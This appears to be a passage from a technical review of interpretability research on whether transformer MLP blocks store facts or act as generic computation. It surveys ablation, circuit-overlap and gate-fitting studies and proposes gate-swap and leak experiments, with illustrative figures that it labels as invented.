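In most models, replacing a block near the middle raised perplexity the least. Replacing the first block raised it the most in Pythia-2.8B but by only 1.77% in GPT-2 Large, so the pattern depends on the architecture as well as the size. Replacing several blocks together raises perplexity substantially, even if replacing each one alone has little effect. Replacing 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks at once raised it by 246%.

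Balogh also replaced four middle blocks in GPT-2 Medium and trained the model further, which improved its perplexity on Wikipedia text by 13.5%. He takes this kind of improvement as a sign that the original blocks were harmful there. But ordinary fine-tuning without any replacement improved perplexity by 14.8%. A version that used learned gates to mix each original block with its linear replacement improved it by 17.3%, but got worse on a separate set of fiction.

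These measurements are limited evidence about storage. A single matrix can store many associations, as Nichani and colleagues proved, and ROME treats W_out as a linear memory. Once an earlier block has turned "Michael Jordan" into a distinctive vector, a linear block could look up his sport. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, few of which require a particular fact, so a linear replacement could lose most of a block's facts and still raise perplexity by only a percent or two. Balogh did not test factual recall, so it remains unknown whether the middle blocks whose linear replacements raise perplexity only slightly lose the facts that Meng and colleagues place in such layers.

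All three of Balogh's papers are preprints, and two cover only GPT-2 Small. The largest model tested has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the six models uses the gated MLP blocks that most recent models have.

### Neurons for cities, states and capitals

Experiments on a larger model with gated blocks gave more mixed results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly the model's output depends on it, and kept the high-scoring ones.

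This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

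We would expect this if the model represents the state separately from the request for a capital. One layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group supports the same reading. Across 50 questions about different states, changing its activation alone switched most answers from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A neuron that affects a whole relation fits the generic account better than the idea that MLP blocks store individual capitals.

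Other neurons are tied to particular content, though some of the labels are loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The groups represent steps in the model's computation, and the link from Texas to Austin would lie in whatever connects them. Steering a group shows that its content matters, but not where the model stores the link. To locate the link, an experimenter could damage the connections into the "say Austin" neurons and check whether the model still answers correctly for other states.

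On a subject-verb agreement test, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. Keeping or removing whole blocks would not reveal this detail.

### Exchanging the gates in sparse layers

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, designed a replacement for the MLP block that separates choosing neurons from using them. For each token, a gating network selects a few neurons from a large pool and gives each a weight g_i. The neurons themselves are linear, so in its simplest form the layer computes

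`output(z) = sum over selected i of g_i · w_out,i · (w_in,i · z)`

Here w_in,i and w_out,i are neuron i's input and output vectors. The gates g_i depend on the input, so they are gate activations rather than fitted mask gates. Copying them from another prompt changes which neurons process the current vector z without replacing z.

Schug trained a four-layer model of this kind on simple children's stories and collected associations such as "The turtle was slow". He then ran a prompt about one noun with gates from a prompt about another. On his scale, 0 means the model's preference between the two nouns' adjectives didn't change, and 1 means it became the same as on the other prompt. The effects were moderate, and were larger when he replaced the gates at the noun than at the last token. The second layer had the strongest effect of any single layer, but replacing the gates in all layers together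 had a much larger one.

The timing matches causal tracing, which also found the main MLP effect at the subject. The shift towards the other noun's adjective suggests that part of the association lies in which neurons the gates select. Those neurons might write the adjective itself, or only something that identifies the noun for later layers. Schug suggests that the effects may be moderate because the model also keeps such associations in its input and output embeddings. The generic account could also explain the moderate effects, since the original noun is still present in z and the newly selected neurons may partly act on it.

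### Pruning heads and losing memorised text

The experiments so far intervene mostly on MLP blocks. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* instead switches off attention heads and leaves every MLP weight unchanged. It removes the heads that the model doesn't need for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. It counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly when it always chooses the most likely next token.

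In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads. With k = 32, the number of memorised passages fell by 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Two Pythia models lost more than 80% of their memorised passages, and their perplexity also improved slightly. Removing the same number of heads at random from GPT-2 XL suppressed memorised text even more, but it raised perplexity to 146.82, so the model predicted all text poorly. Choosing heads by their importance on a different benchmark gave a different set of heads, and removing those also reduced memorisation.

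This result does not establish that the heads stored the passages, because a passage stops counting as memorised after one wrong token. If pruning caused an independent 7% chance of error at each of 32 tokens, only about 10% of passages would still count as memorised (0.93³² ≈ 0.10), close to the observed 8.5%. The model could therefore retain most of its information about each passage.

The model's confidence is consistent with this. Pruning reduced the gap between GPT-2 XL's two highest scores from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Before pruning, heads also concentrated on single positions more often in memorised passages, and more often agreed on which one. Pruning reduced both tendencies, but the study doesn't establish that they cause memorisation, and it didn't examine the MLP blocks.

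The removed heads may have supplied the cue that MLP blocks need for recall, as attention seemed to do in Nguyen and colleagues' small models, or they may have stored some of the text themselves. A more informative test would restore the original attention outputs at a few positions in the pruned model and check whether the model can again produce the rest of the passage.

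## How far different tasks use the same components

If MLP blocks are generic compute, tasks with little in common should still need the same blocks. Li and Subramani measured how far this holds across six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3. Three of the tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and working out which of two people receives an object. The other three were multiple-choice tasks that involved reading an object's colour from a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

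To find a task's circuit, Li and Subramani paired each of its 1,000 prompts with a corrupted version that has a different answer. For each pair, they used gradients to estimate how much patching each component between the model's runs on the two prompts would change the answer, and kept the 10% of components with the largest estimates. The circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They repeated the procedure with two ways of computing the estimates, EAP-IG and RelP. They also ran it separately on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which together total 234 to 1,188 per model, and on single MLP neurons, which total 229,376 to 350,208.

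### The specificity gap

If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt that task more than removing some other task's circuit does. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as

`gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit - average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits`

where each drop is in percentage points of accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing the other five circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap for addition is 30.

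They also measured reuse within a task, the average share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse within a task | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

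When circuits are made of whole components, removing another task's circuit damages performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. Removing the task's own circuit does far more damage than removing another's when circuits are made of neurons, but few of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recur on other prompts. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

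### How circuit size produces overlap

Some of the overlap between whole-component circuits is nearly unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a prompt's top 10% contains 24 components. Under EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. Two circuits with 22 blocks and two heads each must share at least 18 blocks, because the model has only 26. Their overlap, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, is therefore at least 18/30, or 0.60. The actual overlaps in the Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

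The small specificity gap is similarly hard to interpret, because removing more than 20 of 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any task. If accuracy falls close to zero whichever circuit is removed, the gap will also be close to zero, regardless of what the blocks do.

RelP provides a partial check because its Gemma circuits had far fewer MLP blocks, roughly 4 to 13 based on the sizes Li and Subramani report. With these circuits, the gap rose from 0.4 to 13.1 points in the ordinary Gemma model and from 1.1 to 13.7 in the instruction-tuned one. In the other three models, the RelP gap was between -1.0 and 1.1, so the average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

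The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A claim that two tasks share components therefore depends heavily on the method used to find them.

Circuit size doesn't explain all the sharing, though. The tasks also seem to share more MLP blocks than chance would predict. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The addition circuit contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the other five contained roughly 16 to 21 each. If the blocks in each circuit were chosen at random, we would expect about three to appear in all six, and the most that circuits of these sizes allow is about 16.

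The other three shared components were attention heads. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they have nothing to copy. Another attends mainly to the tokens that matter for the task, such as digits in addition and names in the task about who receives an object. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose, but they examined only the heads and left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

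### Why a shared block need not be generic

A block that stores facts on many subjects would also appear in every task's circuit. To explain the overlap, Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks perform general-purpose operations, but their first example of such an operation is storing knowledge, so a block can be general-purpose in their sense and still store content.

Looking at neurons instead of blocks doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Consider four blocks, each of which every task needs:

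| What the block contains | Does it store answers? | Do tasks share the block? | Do tasks share its neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate dictionary for each task, each with its own neurons | Yes | Yes | No |
| All the tasks' facts, spread over every neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One operation that every task uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| A different operation for each task, each with its own neurons | No | Yes | No |

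The dictionaries come from Nandakumar and colleagues' construction for an ordinary transformer, and the spread-out facts come from Garcia and colleagues' construction. Both store content, but tasks share many neurons in one and few in the other. The two blocks that store no answers differ in the same way. For example, neurons that carry a digit could matter for addition but not for the other five tasks, even though they store no particular sum. A large specificity gap for neurons is therefore as compatible with specialised procedures as with stored facts.

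The six tasks also don't include a simple recall task, such as naming a country's capital. The science questions require knowledge from the weights, but the corrupted prompts don't isolate it, because they only reorder the answer options so that the correct letter changes. When the question comes before the options, the model processes the question identically in both runs, since later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Patching an MLP block's output at those positions would therefore change nothing, so the block gets no credit for any fact it retrieves there. The resulting circuits probably describe how the model picks an answer letter better than how it knows the science. Under RelP, the colour task and the science questions had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86, which may reflect their shared multiple-choice format.

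Li and Subramani also report accuracy only for each task as a whole, so their results don't show whether removing a shared block makes the model lose scattered facts or an entire operation.

### Smaller units and reuse within a task

Reuse within a task might be more informative than overlap between tasks. If a model stores each country's capital in separate neurons, the circuits for France and Poland should differ. If it adds one offset to every country's vector, the circuits should be nearly the same. Li and Subramani found little reuse of neurons, which seems to fit separate storage.

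However, a prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues found that about 200 could reproduce subject-verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the 24,000 may contribute very little, in which case we wouldn't expect them to recur in other circuits. But Li and Subramani found that neurons were reused much less than whole components at every circuit size they tried, so this can't fully explain the low reuse of neurons.

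They also repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream. The features were about as specific as neurons. The average gap, as a share of baseline accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and -0.2% for whole components. But on addition, reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The model may therefore use different sets of neurons to do much of the same computation on different sums. If so, low reuse of neurons would not mean that it stores the sums separately.

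The task about who receives an object shows even more clearly that units can vary between examples of a task because the examples mention different things, not only because the weights hold a separate fact for each. A typical prompt mentions Bilbo and Frodo, then has Bilbo give something to someone, and the answer is "Frodo". The names are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store the answers. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, cutting its probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

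Larger neuron circuits were also less specific. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. How specific neurons are therefore depends partly on how many of them the circuit includes.

Whole components can also be specific to a task, at least for addition. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits made only of components that appeared on every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

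### Sharing connections

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the connections between components instead of the components themselves. They studied ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five its use, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

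The median overlap between two tasks was only 0.11. It was 0.15 when both tasks were about form, and 0.11 when both were about use or when there was one of each. These overlaps are still well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the connections each would have an overlap of about 0.01. Differences in circuit size also limit the possible overlap. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the connections on average, and the circuit for naming the colour of an object contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

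These low figures are compatible with Li and Subramani's high ones. Suppose one task uses connections 1, 2 and 3 into an MLP block and another uses connections 3, 4 and 5. Both tasks use the block, but they share only one of the five connections. If the block stores facts, the different connections could carry the names of different subjects. If it acts as generic compute, they could carry different inputs for the same operation. So neither low overlap in connections nor high overlap in blocks shows which role the block has.

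### Shared heads and shared directions

Earlier work on reuse concentrated on attention. In *Circuit component reuse across tasks in transformer language models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, working out who receives an object and naming the colour of an object. Li and Subramani report that the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. A shared copying procedure would naturally explain this overlap, since the model can solve both tasks by copying a word from the prompt. Li and Subramani argue that circuits may also overlap because every task needs certain components. In their own experiments, even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped.

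In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found widely shared heads, but no widely shared MLP weights. They compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small, including subject-verb agreement, comparing numbers, and recalling facts about countries and people. They divided the model into 144 attention heads and 24 MLP matrices, with a W_in and a W_out for each block. For each task, they used 100 examples with five paraphrases each to calculate which small changes to the weights would most affect performance. They then checked whether different tasks depended on the same directions of change.

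They labelled nine units as universal, all of them attention heads in the first three layers. Restricting the residual stream to directions associated with these heads increased the correct answer's lead over the alternative on every task, by 0.86 to 4.51. In the later layers, they found heads tied to one task or to a few related ones. For example, a set of one or two units for country facts raised the correct answer's lead by 0.59 and 0.82 on two country tasks and hardly changed it on the other ten tasks.

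This appears to reverse Li and Subramani's result, in which the shared components were mostly MLP blocks. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues' test is stricter, because it requires two tasks to depend on a unit in the same way. A block with a separate dictionary for each task would fail this test even if every task needed the block, because changing one dictionary's weights would affect only one task. The absence of universal MLP matrices would then fit Li and Subramani's results for neurons quite well.

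The scoring may also put MLP blocks at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues' importance score divides by the number of parameters. In GPT-2 Small, one MLP matrix has 24 times as many parameters as the part of a head that they score. Their cross-task measure rescales heads and MLP matrices separately, which should remove this disadvantage. But they also describe universal units more simply, as those that rank among the most important for most tasks, and a ranking based on the original scores would still have it.

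The labels are not very stable either. Lowering the threshold for "universal" by 20% relabeled 36 of the 168 units, and raising it by 20% relabeled 16. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the universal heads were in late layers instead of early ones, and their effect was mostly indistinguishable from that of random sets of the same size. One late MLP matrix in that model seemed to help with both number comparison and subject-verb agreement, but not clearly more than a random unit would.

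Even heads labelled as specialised can serve other tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the heads labelled as specialised for subject-verb agreement raised the correct answer's lead by 0.53 to 0.80 on the three agreement tasks, but by 0.95 and 2.20 on two tasks about gendered pronouns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model reuses its agreement mechanism to link pronouns to nouns. Whether a unit is labelled as specialised depends on which other tasks it is compared on.

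### Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap counts shared parts without checking whether they can do each other's work. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness, which tests one task's circuit on another task. The connections in the circuit carry their normal values, and all other connections carry values from a corrupted prompt. The score is

`faithfulness = (m_circuit - m_corrupted) / (m_full - m_corrupted)`

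where m is performance on the second task, measured with the circuit alone, with everything corrupted, and with the full model. If these are 3, -1 and 4, the circuit recovers 4/5 of the difference, or 0.8.

Circuits for tasks about form worked better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and circuits for tasks about use likewise worked better on other tasks about use. Yet the overlap figures showed hardly any such division. Two circuits can therefore share few connections and still work to some extent on each other's tasks, perhaps because a model can compute the same result in several ways.

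Cross-task faithfulness comes closer than overlap to measuring whether components are interchangeable, but it replaces the whole circuit at once. If the agreement circuit fails to name France's capital, its attention connections may have failed to bring "France" to the right position, or its MLP connections may have left out the blocks that supply "Paris". To distinguish these causes, an experimenter would have to keep one task's attention components and change only the MLP components.

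## How swap and leak tests work

The swap test exchanges only the MLP mask gates between two tasks. The leak test then checks whether answers from the task that supplied the gates appear in the model's output. No published paper seems to have run either test on MLP gates under these names. The design combines methods developed for other purposes, beginning with Causal Head Gating.

### Fitting gates to a frozen model

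Nam and colleagues place each attention head's gate just before the output matrix W_O. With the model's weights frozen, they fit the gates by minimising

`loss = - sum of log P(answer | prompt, gates) - λ · sum of g`

where g is a gate's value before a sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If a head makes no difference to the answers, the first term leaves its gate wherever it started, so a gate near 1 could mean that the task needs the head or simply that nothing moved the gate.

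The second term separates these cases by pushing each head's value slightly towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. Fitting once with each sign of λ gives each head two values, G+ and G-. Nam and colleagues score a head's helpfulness as G-, its interference as 1 - G+, and its irrelevance as G+ times (1 - G-). A head with G+ = 0.95 and G- = 0.05 follows the push in both fits, so it scores 0.05 for helpfulness, 0.05 for interference and 0.90 for irrelevance.

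A swap test should use the G- gates. The G+ gates leave every harmless component on, so the masks for almost any two tasks would be mostly the same, and swapping them would change little. On Nam and colleagues' syntax task, for example, 63.0% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5.

Nam and colleagues tested the scores by switching heads off one after another. The probability of the correct answer fell when they removed helpful heads, hardly changed when they removed irrelevant ones, and rose when they removed interfering ones. The scores show which heads matter but not what they compute. A head's role can also depend on which other heads are active, and this complicates any test that combines gates from separate fits.

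### From heads to MLP neurons

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to MLP blocks by multiplying each block's output by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. They fitted the gates ten times, each time from a different random starting point and in 100 steps of 16 prompts. About 80% of the fitted values were below 0.1 or above 0.9. They kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of the ten fits.

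They replaced Nam and colleagues' loss with one based on the difference between the best answering token and the best abstaining token, so their gates describe a model's decision to answer a question or say that it doesn't know. For a recall task, an experimenter would keep the MLP gates but return to the original loss.

A shortcut in the same study would spoil a swap test. To save computation, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues fitted gates only for the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model and fixed all the others at 1. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this left more than 600 of about 700 components on. If the masks for two tasks shared that many fixed components, swapping the masks would be unlikely to cause a failure.

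Gates on whole MLP blocks have another problem. The test needs random masks that leave the same number of units on in each layer, but each layer has only one MLP block, so a random mask matched in this way would be identical to the original. The swap test therefore needs gates on neurons. In a gated block, the masked output is

`MLP_m(x) = W_down ( m * s(W_gate x) * W_up x )`

Here m holds one fixed number per neuron, while the gate activation s(W_gate x) still depends on the input.

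Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, fit masks to blocks, heads and neurons at the same time, with a separate sparsity penalty for each kind of unit. Separate penalties seem necessary for a swap test too, because a single neuron usually contributes much less than a head, and a penalty that leaves useful heads on could switch off many useful neurons. On the task about who receives an object, their masks removed half of GPT-2's MLP blocks and 73.6% of the neurons in the blocks' first layer, while accuracy was 95.8%.

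### What replaces a component that is off

A gate of 0 normally acts like zero ablation, and a variant substitutes an average. Haider and colleagues warn that with either, the fit may find a new way to solve the task instead of the one the model uses. They mix two runs instead:

`output = m · clean output + (1 - m) · corrupted output`

The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer. In their example, the model has to complete the year in which a war ended. The war started in 1950 in the clean prompt and in 1901 in the corrupted prompt.

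In a swap test, this method could miss generic compute. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the corrupted prompt asks for the capital of Italy. A neuron that writes the same offset from any country to its capital has the same output in both runs, so the fit can switch it off without affecting the result. The mask would keep the neurons that distinguish France from Italy and leave out the operation both prompts need.

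Replacing outputs with averages over varied text avoids this, but with over 200,000 neurons to choose from and fewer than 200 countries, the fit could well find an artificial combination that happens to produce the right capitals. The experimenter should therefore fit the gates on some countries and test them on others.

Testing a mask on countries it wasn't fitted on also provides evidence about storage. If each country's capital has its own neurons, fitting a mask on France does nothing to preserve the neurons for Poland, so accuracy should fall sharply on the new countries. Accuracy should barely fall if one offset serves every country, but it could also hold up if facts are spread over all the neurons, so only a sharp fall is strong evidence.

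### The procedure and its four pairings

Let A be the task of naming a country's capital and B the task of naming its main language.

1. Fit attention gates a_A and MLP gates m_A together on task A, and fit a_B and m_B together on task B. Repeat each fit from several random starting points.
2. Round the gates to 0 or 1, leaving the same number of neurons on in each layer for both tasks, and check that each task still works with its own gates.
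3. Run the test prompts of each task with all four pairings of attention and MLP gates.
4. Run task A again with a_A and many random MLP masks. To make each one, shuffle m_B within each layer, which keeps the number of neurons on in that layer.

Each mask should leave the same number of neurons on because some tasks need more of the model than others. Nam and colleagues scored 52.6% of heads as helpful (a score of 0.5 or more) for maths but only 25.6% for syntax. If the same applies to neurons, a mask fitted on syntax could fail at maths just because it leaves too few on. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly selects exactly k heads for each mask.

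On prompts about capitals, the four pairings measure different things:

| Attention gates | MLP gates | What accuracy on capitals measures |
|---|---|---|
| a_A | m_A | How well the task works with its own gates |
| a_A | m_B | Whether the MLP neurons selected for languages can replace those selected for capitals |
| a_B | m_A | Whether the attention heads selected for languages can replace those selected for capitals |
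| a_B | m_B | Whether the whole language circuit can name capitals |

Changing only the attention gates is a useful comparison. If the model does as well on the capitals task after this change as it does after a change of MLP gates, both masks may just keep components that most tasks need, and the result is not evidence of anything specific to MLP blocks.

### Retention and leak in a worked example

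Retention is the share of the MLP gates' benefit that survives the swap:

`retention = [acc(a_A, m_B) - acc(a_A, m_random)] / [acc(a_A, m_A) - acc(a_A, m_random)]`

All accuracies are measured on task A. A retention of 1 means B's MLP gates work as well as A's own, and 0 means they work no better than random ones. Retention can fall outside this range because B's gates can do better than A's or worse than random ones.

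Leak measures how often the model gives B's answer to A's question:

`leak = rate of B answers with (a_A, m_B) - rate of B answers with (a_A, m_random)`

For "The capital of France is", the correct answer is "Paris" and the B answer is "French". All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the model names 90% of capitals with its own gates and 30% with random MLP gates. If it names 84% after the swap, then

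`retention = (0.84 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90`

If it names only 42%, then

`retention = (0.42 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20`

Suppose also that the model answers with the country's language on 4% of prompts when the MLP gates are random. In the high-retention case, it does so on 5% of prompts after the swap, so the leak is 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.01. In the low-retention case, it does so on 31%, so the leak is 0.31 - 0.04 = 0.27. In this case, the language gates seem to push the model towards naming languages even when the correct answer is a capital.

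Subtracting the random baseline makes a large difference. Mechanistic Validity's *Cross-Task Transfer* describes a simpler ratio, which is the performance of one task's circuit on a second task divided by the performance of the second task's own circuit. For the weaker swap, this ratio would be 0.42/0.90, or 0.47, which would make the swap look half successful even though random MLP gates gave most of the 0.42 accuracy. The ratio also evaluates a whole circuit at once, so it can't separate the contribution of the MLP gates from that of the attention gates.

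Retention can be imprecise even with a fairly large test. With 150 countries, an accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.03. Dividing by 0.60 raises this to 0.05, so a retention of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.10, before counting the uncertainty in the other two accuracies. The margin grows quickly if random gates do nearly as well as A's own.

### Choosing the comparison gates

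A random mask will share some neurons with m_A by chance. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each mask keeps 1,000, they will share about 100 on average. Some random masks will also include unusually important neurons. The experimenter should therefore use many random masks and report how much their results vary.

A random control can contain the mechanism under study. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swaps attention patterns between two versions of a model and compares selected layers with random sets of layers. Two of the random sets had large effects, which broke a rule set in advance, and both contained a layer that later turned out to matter. In a swap test, excluding such random masks after seeing the results would lower the baseline and could make retention look higher. It's safer to set the rules for random masks before the test and report every mask that meets them.

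The same study tests for programming errors by giving a model its own attention patterns and checking that its scores stay the same. A swap test needs the same check, since loading a_A and m_A through the swap code should give exactly the matched result.

Random masks are also a fairly weak baseline, because they may switch off neurons that the model needs for nearly all text, whereas m_B would keep them. The swap could then beat the random masks even if m_B keeps no neurons that are useful for capitals in particular. To check this, the experimenter can fit a third MLP mask, m_text, on ordinary text that doesn't mention countries. If m_text preserves performance on capitals as well as m_B does, the neurons that matter are the ones the model uses for language in general.

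Another comparison swaps gates between separate fits of the same task, because MLP masks may vary from one fit to the next, as Nam and colleagues' head masks did. Suppose attention gates from one fit on capitals, combined with MLP gates from another, reach only 60% accuracy. With the invented figures above, retention is 0.50 even though the task hasn't changed. A cross-task retention of 0.20 then reflects both the change of task and a poor match between separately fitted gates. Without the same-task comparison, we would attribute the whole drop to the change of task.

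### Transplanting gate activations

Another version of the test exchanges gate activations, as Schug did in his sparse layers. *Prox* (2026) gives separate names to the two values that a SwiGLU block multiplies for each neuron:

`u = W_up x`

`h = SiLU(W_gate x)`

A transplant takes h from one prompt, the donor, and keeps u from another, the recipient. If a neuron has u = 1 in the recipient and u = 4 and h = 3 in the donor, the transplant gives it a value of 1 × 3 = 3. Copying the donor's whole product would give 4 × 3 = 12. Doing that for every neuron is ordinary activation patching, and it would make the block repeat its output from the donor prompt.

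The donor and recipient prompts should line up token by token, as "The capital of France is" and "The language of Poland is" do if each word is one token. The experimenter also has to choose whether to transplant activations in one layer or all of them. If only one layer is transplanted, later blocks still respond to the changed residual stream and may correct it. If all layers are transplanted, none of the MLP gates respond to the output of the recipient's attention heads.

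Changing both the task and the country makes the outcome easier to interpret. Suppose the recipient asks for the capital of France and the gate activations come from the prompt about the language of Poland:

| Answer | What the transplanted gate activations seem to carry |
|---|---|
| Paris | Nothing that overrides the recipient's task or country |
| French | The task of naming a language, but not the country |
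| Warsaw | The country, but not the task |
| Polish | Both the task and the country, or the donor's answer itself |

If the donor prompt were about the language of France instead, "French" could come from the donor's task combined with the recipient's country, or from an answer already encoded in the donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control when it patches attention heads. The donor prompt has the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the particular tokens.

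A higher score for the donor's answer doesn't by itself show that a transplant carried over the donor's task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) moved one attention head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. This raised the score of the donor's answer, but a matched control that did not change the computation raised it even more. A transplant from a language prompt therefore needs a control transplant from another capital prompt. If both make "Polish" more likely by the same amount, the activations probably carry something about Poland but not the task of naming its language.

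### Gates, activations and weights

A rounded mask is the same for France and Poland, so any link between a country and its language must come from the model's weights or vectors. Gate activations carry much more information, because each prompt has thousands of them per layer at each position. They can identify the country and perhaps the answer.

Only an exchange of weights moves everything a block stores, as in the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues ran with random bit sequences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use the same idea to find where training has changed a model. They take a base model and a version with further training in following instructions, give both the same prompt, and copy the weights of one component from the trained version into the base model. Their score is

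`effect = (patched - base) / (trained - base)`

where each term measures how strongly an internal vector shows that the model is following the instruction. For an MLP neuron, they copy its column of W_gate, its column of W_up and its row of W_down, so the new neuron keeps its own gate as well as its input and output.

Swapping activations and swapping weights can give different results, as the repeating block from the section on readouts shows. Suppose training teaches an early layer to write "Paris", and a later block repeats its input in both the base and trained models. Copying that block's output from the trained model into the base model supplies "Paris", so the block looks important. Copying its weights changes nothing, because they are the same in both models. Sun and colleagues make this point about components that collect or amplify a signal from earlier in the model.

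Weight exchange also can't detect content that both models store in the same place. It needs two models because capitals and languages in one model share the same weights, so there are no separate "language weights" to move. An experimenter could train two copies of a model on different invented capitals for the same countries, then exchange their MLP weights. If each model then gives the other's capitals, the MLP blocks store at least part of what distinguishes the two sets.

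| What moves | What stays | What success after the exchange shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask gates | All weights and the current prompt | One task's selection of neurons works for the other | Both selections may include the same stored facts |
| Gate activations | All weights and the recipient's u values | The recipient can use neurons as the donor did | The activations may carry the donor's content |
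| MLP outputs | All weights | The donor's output has the expected effect in a new context | The block may only have repeated earlier information |
| MLP weights | Attention weights and the current prompt | The new weights contain what the behaviour needs | The old attention weights may not fit the new MLP weights |

### High retention when the facts are in the weights

At the invented retention of 0.90, the neurons selected for languages can mostly replace those selected for capitals. MLP blocks could still store content, because both masks may leave the neurons that store "Paris" switched on.

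This is quite likely if the tasks use the same countries. A model might store several facts about France in the same neurons, so a mask fitted on languages would have to keep all of those facts to keep "French". The masks would also share neurons that recognise France or convert its name into a more useful vector. A third task about different subjects, such as the past tense of verbs, would reduce this kind of sharing.

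The experimenter should therefore report how far m_A and m_B overlap. One can divide the neurons into those both tasks share, those only A uses, and those only B uses, as Li and Subramani did when they compared circuits. If each mask keeps 1,000 neurons and 900 are in both, the swap replaces only 100 neurons in each mask. A retention near 1 then mainly reflects the 900 shared neurons.

A stricter baseline keeps the 900 shared neurons on and picks only the other 100 at random. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 with A's own gates, 0.81 after the swap, 0.30 with fully random gates and 0.80 with this stricter baseline (all invented). The usual formula gives

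`retention = (0.81 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.85`

With the stricter baseline, it gives

`retention = (0.81 - 0.80) / (0.90 - 0.80) = 0.10`

The shared neurons account for most of the performance on capitals, and the neurons that only B uses hardly help. Determining whether the shared neurons store facts or perform a generic operation would still require selective ablation.

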